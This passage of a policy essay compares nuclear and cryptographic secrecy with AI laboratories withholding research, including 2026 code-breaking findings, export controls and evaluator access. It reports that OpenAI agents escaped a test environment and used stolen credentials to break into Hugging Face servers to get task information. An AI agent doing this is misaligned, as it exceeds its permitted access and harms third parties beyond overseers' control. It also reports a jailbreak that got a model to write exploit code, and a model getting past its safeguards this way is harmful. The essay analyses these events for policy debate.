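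Inman told the House subcommittee that there were documented cases in which the country had lost vital intelligence because of publication. He could not describe them there, and suggested that members ask the House Intelligence Committee for its conclusions. He also testified that the government had already examined every idea that had emerged from public research, usually years earlier. The House Committee on Government Operations thought this was virtually impossible to prove.

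Part of the claim later became plausible. In 1997 Britain disclosed that three employees of GCHQ, its counterpart to the NSA, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ had made little use of them, while the outsiders' version later protected most commerce on the internet.

The House report also described an NSA warning about a message that the government had already printed. During the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, an earlier NSA director sent a judge a decoded North Vietnamese naval order inside several sealed envelopes. The government argued that publishing it would cost American lives, because the enemy would learn that the NSA could read such messages. A *Washington Post* reporter remembered the text and found it in a volume of Senate hearings printed in 1968.

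Hellman accepted that intelligence mattered but thought the NSA had its priorities wrong. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the agency could break only 4% of the traffic it intercepted. Kahn had no access to NSA records, and the agency never said whether his figure was close. Hellman argued that the United States had the most to lose from weak codes because it was the most computerised country in the world.

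### The House report and voluntary review

In December 1980 the House Committee reported that it had found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born secret, and no law that gave the NSA control over research. But it warned that if Congress did not intervene, cryptography might acquire the born-secret status of nuclear data through regulations or agreements.

The committee advised the NSF to reject the NSA's attempts to involve it in security judgments about cryptography. It also told the NSA to stop answering authors with "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why." Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, had received an answer like this after sending the NSA his 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. About three months later, someone from the agency telephoned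 and asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to comply, but told the committee's staff that he "wanted a decent reason".

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up a group to negotiate with the NSA. Its members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The counsel suggested that the others provisionally accept on faith that public cryptography could endanger the country, since he could not show them the evidence. In May 1980 the group voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint. Deavours, who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew any cryptology.

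In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and a committee with security clearances would advise on disputes, but an author who disagreed could still publish. Davida dissented because he opposed any restraint on private research. Some researchers sent in their papers, and the agency objected to few of them. Others ignored the scheme, which faded as the field grew.

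The voluntary scheme left the Invention Secrecy Act in place. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli researchers, including Shamir. They had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing a secret, and had done the work in Israel and already described it at conferences abroad. The Patent Office soon withdrew the order, reportedly with help from the NSA.

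### What open expertise achieved

The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher designed by IBM, was the first long test of whether outsiders could judge the NSA's work. The government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data, and banks used it too. The reasons for parts of its design were secret. An IBM engineer said that when the company sought permission to export the cipher, it learned that it had unknowingly used classified principles. The NSA asked IBM not to reveal them, and some academics suspected a hidden weakness in the cipher.

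Diffie and Hellman criticised the length of the cipher's key, which they could judge without secret information. There were 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in 20 hours. They estimated that such a machine would cost about $20 million, which a government could afford. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in under three days.

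They were right about the key, but the suspicion of a hidden weakness was mistaken. In about 1990 Shamir and another Israeli academic, Eli Biham, published a general method for attacking ciphers and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM then revealed that his team had known the method in 1974. They had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because the method would have worked against many other ciphers. The secrecy had preserved an advantage for about 16 years without weakening this cipher.

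In 1979, NSA director Bobby Inman called it "totally false" that the agency had intervened in developing the Data Encryption Standard. But the Senate Intelligence Committee had already found that, although the NSA did not tamper with the design, it had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Two government bodies would each hold half of each chip's key, so that police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine it under secrecy rules, and they found it sound. Their report dealt with the cipher and left the rest of the system for later.

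Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had no access to the secret cipher, but he tested a related device that the NSA had supplied. In 1994 he reported that a user could keep the encryption while defeating the part that gave police access. The NSA answered that his technique was too slow to be practical for ordinary telephone calls. That was a fair point, but police access was the government's whole reason for promoting the chip, and determined criminals were the people most likely to put up with the delay. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

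The reviewers were competent, and their conclusions about the cipher have largely held up since the NSA declassified it in 1998. Blaze found the fault because he was free to choose what to test.

Export controls lasted longer. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because the State Department required a licence before he could publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but it then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion. In January 2000 the government let companies export most commercial encryption after a single review, and let programmers post their code online after notifying officials. As in the *Progressive* case, the government changed course before a higher court had settled the constitutional question.

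A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined the claim that critics would agree with officials if they saw the secret evidence. Thirteen of its sixteen members obtained clearances and received classified briefings. In 1996 they concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information. They recommended gradually relaxing export controls but keeping some.

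By then outsiders could also supply replacements for the government's designs. When the Data Encryption Standard became too weak, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an open international contest to design a successor. Fifteen teams entered, and each tried to break the others' ciphers in public. Two Belgians won in 2000, and three years later the NSA approved their cipher for protecting Top Secret information.

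Outsiders could still find flaws more easily than they could get them fixed. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random-number generator in a NIST standard, which the NSA had promoted, could contain a backdoor for whoever designed it. NIST did not advise people to stop using it until 2013, after documents from Edward Snowden renewed the suspicion.

Inman's fears may still have had some basis. Strong encryption now protects hostile governments and criminals as well as banks, and the NSA has never published an account of the intelligence it lost. The controls probably gave the agency some years of easier eavesdropping, but they also caused harm that officials did not foresee. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak codes that companies had once built for export, which exposed visitors to attack 15 years after most of the controls ended.

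Cryptography was also easier for outsiders to learn than weapons design. Researchers needed only mathematics and ordinary computers, and they could test a cipher by attacking it. Businesses wanted the results, and much of the best work came from countries where American secrecy rules did not apply.

### The findings of autumn 2026

Most internet traffic in 2026 relied on public-key codes from the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers had known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the main ones, and NIST had approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics. Many organisations expected the switch to take years.

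On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some codes now in use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported. The agency urged an immediate switch to their replacements.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail three days later in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's replacements and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings, and were not publishing their methods. They now planned to move their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027, several years ahead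 of their earlier schedule.

There are good reasons to withhold the methods. A defence exists but will take time to install, and until then publication would help attackers most. The companies also disclosed enough for other organisations to know they should hurry.

But outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is compatible with "no immediate threat" if the computing power required is far beyond what is available, but outsiders cannot tell how far beyond it is.

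Another discovery from the same weeks shows what independent experts can contribute. Anthropic used AI to find a possible attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the replacement codes. It showed the work to several cryptographers in November and published it on 30 November, after days of rumours that encryption was about to collapse. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of respected cryptographers, then released its own analysis. The group found that the proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks, so it did not threaten the standards in practice. No comparable group has publicly assessed the withheld weaknesses, which the joint statement stressed were unrelated to this work.

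### The pause and the proposed restrictions

On 6 December Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its account, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two anonymous sources. Both said that Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The previous day's joint statement did not mention a pause. VandeHei also reported that the government had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

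According to the same two sources, the NSA was considering three further measures:

- People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes.

The agency had shown its proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. As of 7 December, no such rule was known to be in force. The companies had already begun doing some of what the third measure describes. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used codes.

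VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. That risk is a stronger reason for a pause than the hope of keeping a mathematical fact secret forever, because spies can't steal research that nobody has done. He also wrote that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He described this as "like a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the officials were acting sensibly on encryption.

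Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported government control. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* quotes him as saying the government was right to take on deciding "who sees what, when." His company holds some of the secret findings and needs the government's goodwill, so his agreement is weak evidence that researchers elsewhere would accept the same arrangement.

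Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, treated disclosure and discovery as separate questions, which the pause had combined. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully. She objected to slowing discovery itself, because people trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on the company's success. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement, although her objection is hard to reconcile with a pause in their own research.

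Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thought the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. British officials and American academics reached the same ideas about public-key cryptography within a few years of each other, which supports his view.

A short monopoly might still be useful if it lasted until most systems had changed their codes. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese laboratory could match the ability of an October model by about January 2027, well before even OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish changing their own systems. The estimate is for AI models in general, and finding such weaknesses may also depend on expert guidance and computing power. It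 still suggests that secrecy would last for only part of the changeover. Meanwhile, the pause stops the companies from looking for faults in the new codes.

### Comparison with the born-secret rule

| | Born-secret rule | Invention secrecy order | Proposals reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Under consideration |
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act | Not known |
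| Who is covered | Anyone with data on nuclear weapons or material | Anyone who applies for a patent | People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, and AI companies' customers |
| Who decides | Energy Department | The agency that requests the order | NSA would see findings first; the enforcer is not known |
| How it ends | Officials decide to release the data | After a year, unless the agency renews it | No end reported |

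The largest difference is the missing legal basis. The executive order on classification does not cover purely private work, so it would normally not cover a company's own discovery in mathematics, though it might if a contract gave the government control of the findings. Otherwise the NSA would probably need a new law, as its officials had concluded in 1977, and researchers could challenge that law with the arguments Bernstein used. The agency may not need any law while companies cooperate, as the four centrifuge companies did in the 1960s.

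The proposals would cover fewer people than the born-secret rule. As reported, they would not stop a professor from publishing a new attack she had worked out by hand. But if AI becomes the best tool for testing codes and companies prevent their customers from using it that way, she will still be allowed to look for weaknesses but will lack the best tool for finding them. The independent experts who checked Anthropic's lattice work might then find it harder to check the next discovery.

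For foreigners, the reported rules could closely resemble born secrecy. One of Reuters' sources said officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers in a way that barred them from seeing it. Galison noticed the same oddity in the born-secret rule. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and under such rules the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the most important research for Americans.

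A first look would give the NSA a chance to protect the public, but the agency also intercepts foreign communications and could exploit a new weakness before anyone repaired it. Its public warning on 2 December is evidence that it put defence first in this case, even though this made some of its own eavesdropping harder. Outsiders could not tell whether it did the same with later findings, because they would not know what the companies had shown it.

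Secrecy about the weaknesses found in 2026 could end once most systems use the new codes. Publishing the methods will then do much less harm, although messages recorded earlier will still be at risk. A permanent clearance requirement for AI code-breaking would still apply to researchers after that, because they will need to test the new codes too.

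## Why AI laboratories withhold research, and who can check them

The AI companies that withheld their code-breaking methods in 2026 had been growing more secretive for years. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

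### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It published a small version but withheld the largest because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. Critics said that the company was exaggerating the danger, and that academics could not check its claims without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published a similar model, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing.

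OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model did little harm and gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. But GPT-2 was not yet a product, so OpenAI gave up little money by publishing it.

OpenAI released GPT-4 as a product in March 2023. In its technical report, the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The company did not say which reason applied to which omission. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as strong a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

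By 2026 a laboratory was withholding a whole model and citing safety. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would not sell the model to the public, largely because of its skill at breaking into computers. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity only. According to a footnote, the company's own safety policy did not require these restrictions, so Anthropic could reverse them at any time.

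Declining to sell a finished product loses a company revenue, so it is better evidence of a sincere safety motive than hiding a method from rivals. It is not conclusive, because the limited release also brought Anthropic publicity and closer ties with large customers.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners, had fewer. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude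 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its national security concern in any detail. Anthropic inferred from what officials said that they were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. This left the company in much the same position as Cipher Deavours, the journal editor whom the NSA had asked to withhold a paper without giving a proper reason.

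Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and builds competing models, had found the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also reports that every other model Anthropic tried could write the same code, including older Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of that ability.

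Officials may have feared that a trick which worked on an easy task would also work on a dangerous one. Anthropic answered that nobody had yet found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's abilities, though it expected someone eventually would. Most of the public detail about the dispute came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had better evidence.

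Over the next two weeks the company trained a filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic announced that it would give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and show them its misuse reports before publication.

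Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No federal statute requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that set out a fair and open process based on technical facts.

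### Five kinds of withheld knowledge

The case for secrecy depends on what a laboratory is withholding, though laboratories often defend secrecy as a single policy. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| What the laboratory withholds | Harm that disclosure could do | Commercial value of secrecy | What outsiders cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High for the most capable models, and irreversible | Very high | How the model works inside, and whether old test results still hold |
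| Details of dangerous capabilities | High until a defence is in place | Low | Whether the danger justifies the restrictions |
| Training methods | Indirect, by helping others build similar models | Very high | Whether high scores reflect skill or memorised answers |
| Safety test results | Usually low, unless they reveal a working attack | Moderate | Whether the company keeps its safety promises |
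| Internal incidents | Usually low after repairs | Moderate | The company's track record |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's supervision. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, and much of the difference between them comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests before the main model answers. Someone with Fable 5's weights could leave out the classifiers and have something close to Mythos 5. The company also makes money from the weights by selling use of the model. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input to Fable 5 and $50 per million tokens of output, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release. A competitor with the weights could offer the same service for little more than the cost of running it.

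Researchers who lack a model's weights can still query it if it is public, but they depend on the company to keep it available. Anyone studying Fable 5 on 12 June, for example, had to stop that evening.

Some details are dangerous, such as the flaws that Mythos Preview found in other people's software. Publishing these flaws before programmers had fixed them would have helped attackers, and withholding them earned Anthropic little directly. But a company that announces a danger without giving the details also advertises its product. Customers who hear that a model is "too dangerous to release" will think it is powerful, and they cannot easily check whether that is true. Critics of GPT-2 made this complaint in 2019, when the model was much weaker than the warnings suggested.

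The hazard argument is most convenient for an AI company when it is applied to training methods, because withholding them also protects the company from competitors. Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It described the training data for Mythos Preview only in general terms, as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text written by AI models. The withheld details could help a hostile government build a comparable model without safeguards. They would also help a commercial rival, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two Anthropic had in mind.

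Some facts about training are almost harmless to publish, such as how much a model's training data overlaps with a test's questions. If the data included the questions, the model's score may measure memory instead of skill. A company could disclose the amount of overlap without explaining how it built the model.

Companies publish more about safety tests than about training. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long, although few people could use the model. In it, Anthropic judged the risk of the model acting against its makers' intentions to be very low, but higher than for earlier models, and described problems in its own safety procedures. These unwelcome findings give some reason to trust the rest of the report, but readers still have to take the company's word for how it ran most of the tests.

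Companies can also weaken their commitments after publishing them. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

Incidents provide the track record that Goldman thought laypeople could use to judge experts. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing area and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Publishing an account of such an event does little harm once the victim has repaired the weakness, and it helps other laboratories avoid a repeat. Hugging Face might have noticed this break-in even if OpenAI had said nothing. But if an agent misbehaves only inside a laboratory's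 own computers, outsiders may have no way to learn of it unless the company or an employee tells them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of what companies disclose. It scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could publish. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The researchers asked the companies to report on themselves, gathered public information on six that did not, and discussed the results with the companies.

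The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, a record for the index, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used, and how people used their models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

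The average had been 58 the year before. Part of the fall came from the researchers adding new indicators and making several old ones stricter, but some companies had also become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and stopped in 2025. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

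Concern about harm explains little of this pattern. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored above Midjourney, whereas the companies with the most capable models should have scored lowest if they withheld information mainly to prevent harm. Companies that sell mostly to other businesses disclosed far more than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflect how highly each company prioritizes transparency.

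IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM has less to protect because it does not compete to build the most capable models. The index is also a limited guide to safety because it gives a point for publishing a fact, whether the fact is reassuring or alarming. A company gains as much by disclosing its energy use as by disclosing a model's dangerous ability.

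### The terms on which evaluators get access

Outside evaluators can test a model themselves as well as read the company's reports. Before a model's release, they can do this only if the company invites them, and the index found that only some companies do. Anthropic let several groups, including government bodies, test Mythos Preview for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, and considered their results in its own risk assessment. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards.

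Evaluators who want access to more information may have to accept limits on what they can publish. METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it, and that it had not accepted an approval requirement for its other published reports. The agreement probably made the evaluation better informed. METR's disclosure of the approval requirement helped readers judge the report, but they could not know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

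Once a model is released, anyone can choose their own tests, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 and Matt Blaze did earlier with the Clipper device. Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks, although the company decides how serious each report is. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. Publishing the scale would help outsiders see whether a company or a government had overreacted.

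Governments can demand more than private evaluators can. In December 2026 VandeHei described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading models for weaknesses. But Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Even well-qualified government testers may leave the public dependent on what officials and companies choose to release.

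### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does, but they depend on the company for their access and salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, OpenAI was sharing less safety research than its charter had predicted.

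In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks after other channels fail (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). About half of the signatories stayed anonymous. The signatories also complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

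In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang helped lead the programme that builds formal arguments for a model's safety.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not describe what they had disclosed. OpenAI also sent its staff an internal memo, according to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing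 of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers dispute that the policies were clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, which encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could lead to dismissal the next, their former colleagues could not tell what the company allowed. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting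 safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that most of the staff ignored, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because their work had become inconvenient. Or they may have shared something that any company would protect. METR published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, so OpenAI had not prevented the investigation. An outsider would need the policies, the messages and the findings of the internal inquiry to decide between the accounts, and all of these belong to OpenAI.

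Oppenheimer had a hearing, but a private company does not have to hold one. The effect on remaining staff may matter more than the three cases, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

### How well the nuclear comparison fits

On the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, CIA Director Ratcliffe told an Amazon conference in Washington that the most advanced AI models have capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). His speech was mainly about how the CIA could buy and use new technology faster, and he did not propose classifying AI research. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI chips to nuclear weapons at the World Economic Forum, as Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026)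 reported. People therefore use the nuclear comparison to support quite different policies.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. A president who orders a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas a company that releases a model causes harm, perhaps on a large scale, only through what others later do with it. She sees no nuclear equivalent to giving the public a powerful technology that anyone can adapt. But she finds the comparison useful in one respect, because in both fields a single person can make a decision that endangers millions.

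The most important difference between AI secrecy and nuclear secrecy is legal. An AI company's secrets rest on contracts with its staff and on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to hide. The company can sue someone who steals a training method or breaks a promise to keep it confidential. But American trade-secret law lets anyone discover the same method independently, or work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully, and then publish it. A physicist who tries to publish a secret way of enriching uranium risks an injunction even if they reinvented it themselves.

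Several companies also hold much the same knowledge, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Korbak, for example, worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. A government or customer that loses confidence in one laboratory can find qualified experts at another, whereas it could hardly find qualified weapons designers outside Los Alamos and Livermore. The cost of computing keeps most newcomers out of the field, and would even if every company published its methods.

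Secrets about AI abilities also lose their value quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that models with downloadable weights took about 4.4 months to match the best closed models in the length of tasks they could complete. Mozilla promotes open models, but the research group Epoch AI found a similar average gap of about four months on its own index. Neither figure measures hacking skill separately, so the gap may be longer or shorter for the abilities that worried Anthropic and the government.

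In the earlier test for secrecy, these figures mean that F, the chance that adversaries already have the knowledge, rises within months. Keeping a model's weights secret can give programmers a few months to repair their software, and that may be well worth doing. But it cannot justify decades of silence about the model's abilities, as a low F might for a weapon design. The estimates compare released models, however, and laboratories hold stronger ones that outsiders have not seen.

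The short gap between open and closed models also doesn't remove the companies' advantage, because by the time open models match a closed one, its maker usually has a better one. Although each secret expires, the same few companies keep holding the newest ones, which are the most relevant to whether the next release is safe.

### Profit, and secrets with no end date

AI companies have a commercial motive for secrecy that the Atomic Energy Commission mostly lacked. The Commission wanted to protect its programme, but it did not lose sales when a rival learned its methods. An AI company may sincerely fear misuse and also profit from withholding research, and its managers may not know which reason persuaded them. Outsiders can learn most from cases where the two motives conflict. Anthropic put safety ahead of immediate revenue when it decided not to sell Mythos Preview. Companies protect their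 reputations, but hardly anyone's safety, by not disclosing the overlap between training data and tests.

The Atomic Energy Act requires officials to keep reviewing nuclear secrets classified as Restricted Data, but nobody has to review whether an AI company still needs a secret. In 2023, OpenAI cited safety and competition as reasons for withholding GPT-4's size. It still had not published the size when it removed the model from ChatGPT in April 2025, although several downloadable models were by then at least as capable. A California law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the nature of each omission, but the law sets no date for disclosing the missing parts.

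Secrecy also makes claims about international competition hard to check. The security writer Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, argues that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning, so the public must rely on numbers from companies that profit from the race. She cites a January 2026 memorandum in which the Defense Secretary treated an AI arms race as a fact and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Her claim is too strong for released models, which groups such as Epoch AI test and rank independently, but it is more convincing for unreleased ones, where officials may be acting on evidence that only the companies and a few agencies have seen.

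Supporters of open models want to solve the problem by publishing the weights. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points to a Swiss public consortium that released a national model along with its data and training code, and to farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease. Neither the consortium nor the farmers needed a company's permission. Outsiders can examine open models for as long as they like, and no company or government can switch the models off overnight. According to Krikorian, officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

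But researchers can download a model's weights and test it thoroughly without learning how its makers built it or what went wrong in the process. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data in the detail that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, yet they scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index.

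The laboratories reply that they cannot take back weights once they are published. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could train a new filter and apply it to every user within weeks. The maker of a downloadable model could publish a safer version, but users could keep the old one. That is a strong reason to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models until defences improve. It does not apply to test methods, records of incidents or the terms of an evaluator's contract, which a company could publish without releasing the weights.

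## Ways to keep hazards secret without making the keepers permanent

Neither the Energy Department nor an AI company faces a deadline for justifying why it keeps something secret. Such deadlines are one of several ways to protect dangerous knowledge while giving outsiders back some ability to judge, correct or replace the people who hold it.

### Expiry dates

Under an expiry rule, information becomes public on a set date unless an official gives a good reason for more secrecy. Outsiders can then compare the incumbents' claims with what happened, and universities can teach the methods to potential replacements. These benefits arrive late, so the rule does little to help anyone judge a programme while it is running.

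Researchers who find flaws in software work with much shorter deadlines. They tell the software's maker about the flaw privately and set a date for publishing it. Babbush and Neven (2026) point out in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google's Project Zero and the CERT/CC centre at Carnegie Mellon University both use strict deadlines. The maker cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely, because somebody outside the company controls the date.

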